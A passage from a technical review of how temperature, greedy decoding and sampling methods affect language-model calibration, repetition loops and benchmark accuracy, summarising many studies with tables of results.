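Reasoning affects calibration too. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, base models that wrote a chain of thought were underconfident on school-level mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right but often led the other answers by only a small margin, so a majority vote was much more accurate than one sample. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder mathematics. Althoubi found that a higher probability for a model's answer could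 predict that the answer was correct with reasoning switched off, but wrong with reasoning switched on.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found more encouraging results when it compared the confidence stated by a reasoning model and an ordinary model, each with 32 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the reasoning model's calibration error was 0.070 and the ordinary model's was 0.129, although both were about 72% accurate. However, stated confidence is separate from the token probabilities that greedy decoding uses.

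Users cannot easily check whether a model meets the conditions for greedy decoding. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating calibration from a small set of questions with known answers. Users could also compare decoding methods directly on the same questions.

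### Sampling at uncertain steps

Many sampling methods allow more randomness when the model is uncertain, on the assumption that several continuations are reasonable. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* that reasoning tasks call for less randomness when the model is uncertain. Their method, Greedy-Threshold, takes the most probable token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and samples normally otherwise.

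Researchers checked how often a model's top-ranked tokens matched the next token of a reference solution. With a small Qwen2.5 model, the top token matched about 91% of the time when the model was most confident, and the second-ranked token matched only 4% of the time. Matches became rarer as confidence fell, even for the top token. This measure is imperfect because it counts different but equally valid wording as wrong.

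Li and colleagues also tested the effect on final answers. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, they sampled only at steps where the top token's probability fell within a set range and used greedy choices everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident steps did not improve majority votes, while sampling at steps with a top probability between 0.3 and 0.6 helped most. The results support greedy choices at very uncertain steps, but not throughout a response.

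The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 responses on GSM8K, with ordinary sampling at T = 1 and with Greedy-Threshold:

| Model | Sampling at T = 1 | Greedy-Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The benefit disappears in the larger models, probably because they are rarely so uncertain. With the smallest model, excluding tokens with a probability below 0.05 worked much better than Greedy-Threshold and raised the vote to 46.7%. Most of the available gain therefore came from removing unlikely tokens, which does not require greedy decoding.

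Greedy-Threshold also helped GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The share of correct responses rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on AIME 2024 and from 56.1% to 59.9% on AIME 2025. The accuracy of majority votes over 32 responses barely changed, and both tests are small. The study did not compare Greedy-Threshold with fully greedy decoding, so it does not show which is more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues' version of power sampling rewrites text from uncertain points, but unlike ordinary sampling, it can reject a less probable rewrite.

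## Repetition loops at low temperature

Even when the correct answer is the model's most probable one, a greedy response must reach it before the token limit. Sometimes the model instead repeats the same text or reasoning step until the software cuts it off. These loops are probably the clearest way that temperature zero reduces accuracy. They mainly affect small reasoning models and models compressed to save memory.

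### How repetition reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues had seen cases in which each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text. When it continued a passage about a lunar crater with greedy decoding, it soon began repeating a sentence about the crater's location over and over. In the human-written Wikipedia text, only 0.02% of sentences directly repeated the one before.

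Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and strings of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time. Further repetitions raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect.

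A model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone, because it can copy the word from the earlier sentence. Copying is often useful, since names and set phrases recur in long documents. But the model also copies whole sentences, and every copy makes the next one more likely.

Sentences that were initially more probable gained probability faster with repetition and leveled off higher. Greedy decoding therefore makes loops likely. It writes highly probable sentences, which are the most prone to repetition, and once the repeated tokens rank first at every position, it always picks them.

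### When a loop cannot end

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out exactly when a model can leave a loop. The chance of repeating the loop once more is the product of the probabilities that the decoding rule gives each of its tokens. If every loop token is the most probable one at its position, greedy decoding gives each a probability of 1, so the loop continues. Ordinary sampling from the full vocabulary always leaves some chance of escape.

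That chance can still be too small to matter. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long, the model gives each loop token a probability of 0.99, and a single rival token has the remaining 0.01. The table shows the chance that the loop lasts for at least 100 more copies:

| Temperature | Chance of 100 more copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

Real loops are harder to leave than this because self-reinforcement makes the next loop token more probable as the loop goes on. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the typical odds in favour of the next loop token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

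Truncation can trap a model in a repetition loop even at temperatures above zero. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the most probable token when its probability is at least 0.9, so it behaves like greedy decoding at that step. In Chen and Wang's tests, this setting made it impossible to escape 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature makes this worse if the software applies it before truncation. At T = 0.7, a loop token needs a probability of only 0.823 to become the sole candidate.

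Chen and Wang also had models write structured output, such as tables, lists and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At its developers' recommended settings, which include T = 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 responses. Without truncated sampling, it still did so in 53, although escape was always possible in principle. At T = 1 without truncated sampling, the number fell to 24. Llama-3.1-8B had 54, 40 and 0 such responses under the same three settings. Loops are therefore a problem at moderately low temperatures as well as at zero.

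### Which reasoning models loop

Instruction training and better data had made loops less common by the time reasoning models appeared. Loops became more common again with these models because a long chain of thought contains many steps that add nothing new, such as restating the problem, checking a result or starting again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, allowing up to 30,000 tokens per response.

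The researchers count a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. A looser rule, which required only a 10-token string appearing 10 times, flagged 49% of QwQ-32B's greedy responses instead of 4%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a mathematical expression that came up often in a calculation. The strict rule probably misses some real loops, because a model can repeat the same step in different words.

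| Model | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Every model looped at temperature zero, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The Qwen and OpenThinker models showed the same patterns on GPQA.

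The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on responses written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. The teacher looped in about 4% of responses. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop equally often, but the smaller student looped in 30%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The comparison supports this well for distilled models, but it does not explain why the teacher loops at all.

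Harder problems also produced more loops in most models. The researchers ranked the 15 problems of each AIME exam by each model's accuracy at T = 0.8 and compared the five hardest with the five easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy responses looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated indefinitely that they would now produce the answer in plain text. Pipis and colleagues' preliminary explanation is that the models reach this point more often on easy problems because they solve them more often.

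OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into a reasoning loop on a problem in which twelve letters are randomly grouped into six two-letter words and the words are listed alphabetically. The task was to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept restating that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order and never got further.

The researchers cut the response off just before the final loop and let both models continue from there. At temperature zero, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and had GPT-5 check whether each contained a key insight. By its count, 34 of the teacher's continuations did, but only 1 of the student's. At T = 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student could therefore move forward from this point, but it gave the useful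 steps far less probability than the teacher did.

### Hard steps and easy steps back

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that errors in learning can lead to loops. One occurs when the step that makes progress is hard to learn but a step back, such as restating a fact, is easy.

Suppose that at some point the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and steps back with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding with the teacher would always move forward. Now suppose the student can't distinguish the right forward step from the other n − 1 possible ones. To maximize the probability of the training text, the student has to split the 0.7 evenly among all n, giving each 0.7/n. The step back is the same every time, so it keeps its full 0.3.

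With five look-alikes, each forward step has a probability of 0.14, while stepping back has a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore steps back, even though the student gives the forward steps a combined probability of 0.7. When the student returns to the same point, it steps back again. If the teacher steps back with probability p, greedy decoding loops whenever n is larger than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3 that is about 2.3, so three look-alikes are enough.

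The arithmetic is the same as when several less probable texts share an answer. When sampled at T = 1, the student moves forward 70% of the time, although usually along a wrong path. It moves forward about 52% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 19% at T = 0.25.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a puzzle. A start point leads to a junction, where five separate paths branch off to different ends, one of which is the goal. The prompt lists all the links and names the start and the goal. Each training text is a walk that, at every point, moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard to learn, because every later point has just one link leading onward.

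At temperature zero, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking one of the five paths at random. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong path, so the model learned to take the same path again after each jump back.

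The researchers then added exploration to the training walks, which took the correct path with probability 0.5, took a wrong one with probability 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. The model trained on these walks had close to zero accuracy with greedy decoding and 72.25% at T = 1. Much like a real reasoning model that benefits from sampling, it can try a path, fail and try another.

When the paths were shorter, which made the choice at the junction easier to learn, a 12-layer model reached the goal almost every time at any temperature and almost never looped. Loops returned when the model was smaller. On a slightly harder version of the short puzzle, greedy responses went back from the junction to the start about 10 times on average with a 2-layer model and about 53 times with a 1-layer model, but never with the 12-layer model. This fits the finding that smaller reasoning models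 loop more.

### Small errors that recur

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn, if a model makes the same small error each time it faces the same choice. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each walk followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the end was not the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 at the junction.

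The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, at roughly 0.15 to 0.25, and it tended to favour the same paths on every visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to a path that had already failed. The most visited path in each response averaged 11.84 visits, and the model reached the goal 44.43% of the time.

At the positive temperatures tested, the average fell to about 2.1 visits and accuracy rose to about 99%. Sampling works well here because the errors are small. Even if the right path has a probability of 0.15 on each visit, a sampled walk takes it within 20 visits 96% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes it if another path always ranks higher.

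The model's bias toward certain paths is at least partly learned, and does not come only from having its earlier choices in the text. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, yet that path was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the top-ranked path.

Something similar happened in a real model on a second AIME problem, which is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake that led to a contradiction, started again, and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times. GPT-5 judged that all 50 of the teacher's continuations from the first contradiction at T = 0.7 escaped the error, compared with 19 of the student's.

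The student later fell into another loop while listing sets of three digits. From that point, the teacher also looped in all five of its greedy attempts. By then the text contained a lot of repeated and mistaken reasoning, which Pipis and colleagues suggest may make even a stronger model loop.

Hard steps and recurring errors can reinforce each other. In another version of the puzzle, with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A student that can't tell the paths apart still learns to recognise a wrong path after trying it. Its best prediction then gives that path its training probability of 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The path that just failed ranks first, so greedy decoding takes it again. Accuracy was 15.0% with greedy decoding and 79.8% at T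 = 1.

Self-reinforcement makes any of these loops harder to leave. In the puzzle with the hard junction, the model's probability of jumping back normally did not rise towards 1 as a loop went on, but it did when the researchers replaced one training text in a thousand with a walk that looped forever. At T = 0.2, in the version without exploration, this change raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 and cut accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few heavily repetitive documents in ordinary training data could have a similar effect.

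Pipis and colleagues retrained the puzzle models after another researcher pointed out an error in how their code handled padding. The correction changed some results, including the strength of self-reinforcement in one setting, but not their main conclusions. They acknowledge that the puzzle is far simpler than real reasoning. The examples from real models only roughly match the two mechanisms. The experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not what share of loops in real models they explain.

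### Loops and the token budget

A loop lowers accuracy mainly by using up the token budget. Quantized models show this clearly. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes each token cheaper to compute. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, compressed two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per parameter to 2 and gave them up to 32,000 tokens per response. The table compares greedy decoding with T = 0.6 on MATH-500:

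| 2-bit model | Accuracy | Responses with a loop | Responses that hit the limit | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, T = 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B, T = 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B, T = 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, T = 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

At 16 bits and T = 0.6, the two models scored 93.0% and 92.4%, so sampling recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to compression. With the 32B model, sampling halved the share of responses that hit the limit but raised accuracy by only 4.4 points, or 22 problems. One reason is that a response can hit the limit and still be correct if the model wrote its answer before it began to loop. This must have happened with the 8B model, since 16.0% of its greedy responses were correct even though 98.0% hit the limit.

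Alimaskina and colleagues therefore distinguish loops that begin before the model has given an answer from loops that begin afterwards. Their program detects when a 20-token string appears four times within 1,024 tokens. If the model has already given an answer, the program stops the model and returns that answer. If not, it reruns the problem with the 16-bit version. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 73.2% for the 32B model and from 17.2% to 74.2% for the 8B model. Most of the 8B model's gain probably came from the 16-bit reruns, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the compressed model could do by itself.

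A higher token limit does not solve the problem. On GPQA, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the 16-bit version of the 32B model more accurate, but the 2-bit version's accuracy barely changed while its responses became much longer.

In *Beyond Sharpening*, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did better at T = 0.6 than with greedy decoding. Its greedy failures also came mostly from running out of tokens, with 92% of the failed responses hitting the length limit. The study then interrupted these responses at various points and forced the model to answer. For 54.8% of them, the model answered correctly at least once.

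Together these figures imply that forced answers could have corrected about 19% of greedy responses, raising greedy accuracy from 0.617 to about 0.81. This is a best case, because a user would not know when to interrupt the model. At T = 0.6, forcing an answer at the length limit raised accuracy from 0.733 to 0.802. The 0.81 and 0.802 figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that greedy decoding did worse mostly because it failed to finish, and much less because of bad reasoning.

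Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has no instruction training, did even worse with greedy decoding in the same study. It scored 0.127, compared with 0.315 at T = 0.6, and 63% of its greedy responses fell into loops.

Loops make a model slower as well as less accurate. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model with greedy decoding to explain the code of financial software. A job that normally took 28 minutes took between 40 and 160 minutes when the model repeated itself, which happened in 75% to 80% of runs.

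### Raising the temperature

Many providers of open reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. In Pipis and colleagues' tests this largely worked, but the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures. In the puzzle with the hard junction, the model trained with exploration needed 67.4 tokens on average at T = 1, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. Where the errors were small, the lengths were almost the same, at 29.56 and 29.92 tokens.

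They conclude that raising the temperature is a reasonable fix when a model's learning errors are small and a stopgap when they are large. Randomness lets the model leave a loop, but it does not make the right step more probable relative to the others. The 2-bit Qwen3-8B results fit this view, since sampling at T = 0.6 hardly helped a model that compression had badly damaged.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using problems built to trigger loops. Higher temperatures made loops less frequent, but loops of repeated digits and calculations persisted even at T = 1. Proprietary models generally repeated themselves less than open ones, although on the numerical problems all except the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 series still scored above 15% on the study's loop measure. According to the study, a higher temperature also often makes reasoning less accurate, so raising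 it to avoid loops may reduce accuracy on problems where the model would not have looped.

### Penalising repetition

Many programs let users lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can break loops without raising the temperature. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has appeared at least once. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each time the token has appeared. In most programs, the repetition penalty divides the token's score by a fixed factor if the score is positive and multiplies it by that factor if the score is negative.

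Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum can't end every loop. A presence penalty of 1 divides the odds of a repeated token by about 2.7. If the model favours a loop token by 400 to 1, the penalty reduces the odds to about 150 to 1, and greedy decoding still picks the loop token. In ten of their eleven models, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and a presence penalty of 1 could not escape 77% to 100% of the repeated passages. With a frequency penalty that counted every earlier appearance in the text, sampling could escape all of them, because that penalty grows with each repetition.

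*LZ Penalty* (2025) found that under a growing penalty, a model may repeat one token until the penalty becomes too large, then pick another token to repeat. The penalty also builds up on common words in any long text, even when the model isn't looping. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a fixed repetition penalty of 1.15 or more reduced some loops, but calls it unreliable because it can make unrelated output worse.

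A newer method called DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated sequence that the next token would extend. To protect formatting, DRY stops counting at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Loops made of short lines can survive because the count never gets high. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between these stopping points.

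They propose counting how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, and increasing the penalty exponentially with that count. The table shows how the methods did with five models at T = 0.6. The loops come from 1,800 responses with structured output, and the accuracy comes from GSM8K and MATH-500, where they tested two of the models:

| Method | Loops that ran to the limit | Accuracy on mathematics |
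|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings only | 319 | Baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY plus the new count | 0 | About the same as DRY |
| The new count alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

DRY hurt accuracy because it starts penalising repetition after only a few matching tokens, and a mathematical derivation must constantly reuse the same expressions. Penalties also interfere when the user wants repetition. When users asked for a text to be copied word for word several times, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it.

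Ending a loop does not guarantee a good response. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested eight models on texts of about 16,000 tokens. At T = 1 with strict truncation, 95% to 100% of the texts contained loops. DRY cut the rate to between 27% and 38%, but judges' quality scores changed by at most 0.2 points.

Wang, Zou and Min found that a presence penalty of 1.2 fixed only one of the three kinds of loop in their system. Beam search with a width of 5 fixed all three without randomness, but only if the search stopped once it had found five complete texts. Without that setting, 60% of runs still had loops. These results come from one company's system, so they may not apply to long chains of thought.

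### Changing the training

Researchers disagree about whether loops come mainly from the training text or from the network itself. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the best evidence for the influence of training text comes from GPT-2 experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. Other researchers point to circuits that networks develop for copying earlier text. The two explanations are compatible, because the training text also affects whether such circuits form.

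Changing how a model is trained can reduce its tendency to loop. Xu and colleagues repeated sentences many times and trained their model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. The model then repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text no worse than before. Wang, Zou and Min trained on pairs of responses, one normal and one with a passage repeated up to 16 times, so that the model learned to favour the normal one. This reduced all three kinds of loop and took 15 to 18 hours of GPU time for each, though new kinds may require further training.

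For reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues tried changing the examples that a student model learns from. In the puzzle with five equally likely paths, they lowered the probability of any path the walk had already tried by 0.1 and shared the difference among the untried paths. With greedy decoding, the new model always reached the goal and never took the same path twice. They also suggest adding short hints to the parts of a teacher model's reasoning that are hard for the student model, but they have not tested this.

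Reinforcement learning sometimes removes loops as a side effect. In *Beyond Sharpening*, 25 steps of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.094 to 0.634, mostly because the model stopped repeating the problem. The same kind of training improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but almost all of the gain disappeared when the original model also had to answer at the length limit, so the training had mainly taught the model to finish in time. However, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning, looped about as often as the original.

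## Measured accuracy at different temperatures

Raising the temperature can stop a model from looping, but it also makes unlikely tokens more common, and some of those tokens are mistakes. To measure the net effect, researchers have given models the same questions at several temperatures and scored single responses, without voting. Accuracy usually differed by a few points or not at all between T = 0 and T = 1. But greedy decoding does much better than sampling from the full vocabulary at T = 1 when small models write code or do arithmetic, and much worse when a model tends to loop or stop without answering.

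### Early studies

Renze and Guven tested nine models released between November 2022 and April 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The multiple-choice questions came from ten sets on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. All nine models answered a 100-question exam, and GPT-3.5 also answered one with 1,000 questions. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

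No model's overall accuracy changed significantly with temperature between 0 and 1. For GPT-3.5 on the longer exam, the p-value was 0.403, so chance alone would produce differences at least as large about 40% of the time. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly, and at about 1.6 it wrote incoherent text and answered no questions correctly. Renze and Guven recommend temperature zero for solving problems because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

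This is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The test treated the eleven temperatures as independent groups, although every group contained the same questions. If the groups were independent and temperature had no effect, the test statistic would average 10. On the shorter exam it was below 4 for seven of the nine models, so the test was probably not sensitive enough to detect a small effect. Most models' accuracy did fall slightly as the temperature rose.

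Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 from the full vocabulary. The table gives greedy accuracy followed by single-sample accuracy, in percent. HumanEval tests short programs written by the model, MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's response over a reference response.

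| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Redux | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 / 73.1 | 48.2 / 35.7 | 52.1 / 49.6 | 17.5 / 18.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 / 81.0 | 55.5 / 36.4 | 65.5 / 64.3 | 23.1 / 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
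| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling for every model on GSM8K and HumanEval, by up to 26.7 points. Song and colleagues point out two exceptions to this pattern on other tests. Sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval, and it also did better for Llama-3-8B on MMLU-Redux. They suggest that sampling does better on AlpacaEval because its requests are simpler than those in a similar test, Arena-Hard, and half of them ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding. They have no explanation for the Llama-3-8B result.

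The gaps between greedy decoding and sampling on MMLU-Redux are small enough that an inconsistency in the reported scores can change which method looks better. For Qwen2-7B, the study gives a greedy score of 64.4 in one table and 61.0 in another, with the same sampling average of 61.7 in both. Greedy decoding therefore scores either 2.7 points above the sampling average or 0.7 below it, depending on which greedy score is right.

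The gaps on HumanEval are for sampling from the full vocabulary at T = 1, and sampling at T = 0.6 with truncation would probably reduce accuracy much less. Very small models also lost a lot of accuracy with sampling. On GSM8K, Qwen2-1.5B scored 63.1% with greedy decoding and 36.5% with sampling.

### Small open models in 2026

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran thirteen open models with up to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Each model answered 50 questions from each test, three times at each temperature, with long reasoning modes switched off. Ten of the models also answered with greedy decoding as part of a larger comparison. The table shows eight of them on MMLU-Pro, in percent, sampling from the full vocabulary:

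| Model | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 45.3 |

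Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling at T = 0.7 for five of the eight models, and its average lead across all eight was 2.8 points. On GSM8K, its average lead across ten models was only about 1.2 points, and nearly all of that came from Hermes-3, which scored 10.7 points lower with sampling.

The models differed much more at T = 1.3. Six of the thirteen lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro compared with T = 0.7, while the other seven lost at most 10. Wrong answers did not become more common in the six models with the largest losses, and most of the loss came from responses that contained no answer. In one such response, Llama-3.1-8B began a sensible calculation of gross profit, drifted into unrelated words and continued until it reached the token limit.

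Post-training affects how well a model tolerates higher temperatures. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share the same base model, but Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro as Llama-3.1 did. Release date is a poor predictor of this tolerance. Of the two models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was sensitive to temperature and Gemma-4-E4B was not. Even tolerant models lose accuracy when the temperature is high enough. Compared with its score at T = 0.7, Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K score was about 3 points lower at T = 1.3, 15 points lower at 1.5 and 84 points lower at 2.0.

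Truncation recovered most of the accuracy lost at high temperature but added little where accuracy had not dropped. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.8% on MMLU-Pro with top-nσ sampling and 7.0% without truncation. Top-nσ keeps only the tokens whose raw scores lie within a chosen number of standard deviations (here one) of the highest score. Temperature divides every score by the same number, so it never changes which tokens qualify. In the six robust models that La Rosa tested with truncation, no truncation method clearly beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0.

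All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, because the test lists its questions by subject and La Rosa took the first 50. On a second set covering all 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

### Hard mathematics and reasoning models

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 39 problems of mathematical olympiad difficulty. They gave it each problem once at each of four temperatures, either on its own (a zero-shot prompt) or with an instruction to solve it step by step. The table shows how many problems it solved with its reasoning mode on:

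| Temperature | Problem only (of 39) | With "step by step" (of 39) | Both prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 | 43 |

Salah and Muneer's experiment does not show that any temperature was better than another. They conclude that the zero-shot prompt works best at T = 0.4 to 0.7, where accuracy was 59.0% compared with 53.8% at zero, but the difference is only two problems. Even if no other results changed, chance alone would favor the same setting on both problems half the time. The other prompt did best at T = 1, and the combined totals for both prompts range only from 42 to 44 correct answers.

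The paper also reports that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14.3 at T = 1. The gain was larger at T = 1 because the model solved only 3 of 78 without reasoning, compared with 7 of 78 at T = 0. With reasoning, it solved almost the same number at both temperatures.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, ran a larger but less direct test. Five models with roughly 12 to 14 billion parameters answered all 500 MATH-500 questions under four prompt templates, once with greedy decoding and once at T = 0.7. The researchers measured how much chain of thought improved accuracy over a direct answer. Sampling changed this gain by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.4 to 1.0) when they asked for a direct answer, and by −0.7 points (−1.8 to 0.4) when they forced one by starting the answer themselves and allowing 16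 more tokens.

The result suggests that T = 0.7 had little effect on accuracy but does not prove it, because a gain is the difference between two accuracies and would stay the same if sampling lowered both equally. Ariel and colleagues also report a change of 0.0 points (−0.8 to 0.8) in the share of direct answers longer than 16 tokens. This figure does not measure accuracy.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison of greedy decoding and sampling at T = 0.6, with three samples per question. On ProsQA, a planning test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 95.0% with greedy decoding and 97.2% with sampling. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.7% with greedy decoding and 60.0% with sampling. The scores are consistent with 60 questions per test, which would make the differences about one question and four questions respectively.

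Gaps are larger for some reasoning models that loop, such as the 11.6-point lead for T = 0.6 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Beyond Sharpening*. Accuracy appears to vary less with temperature in stronger open models. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tested Qwen3.8-27B in thinking mode on 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with two samples each and up to 32,000 tokens per response. The model solved 61% to 64% with every truncation method at temperatures up to 1. At T = 1.3, accuracy fell to 51% with top-p sampling at p = 0.95 but stayed at 63% with stricter methods. The paper does not compare these results with greedy decoding.

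### Code, agents and structured output

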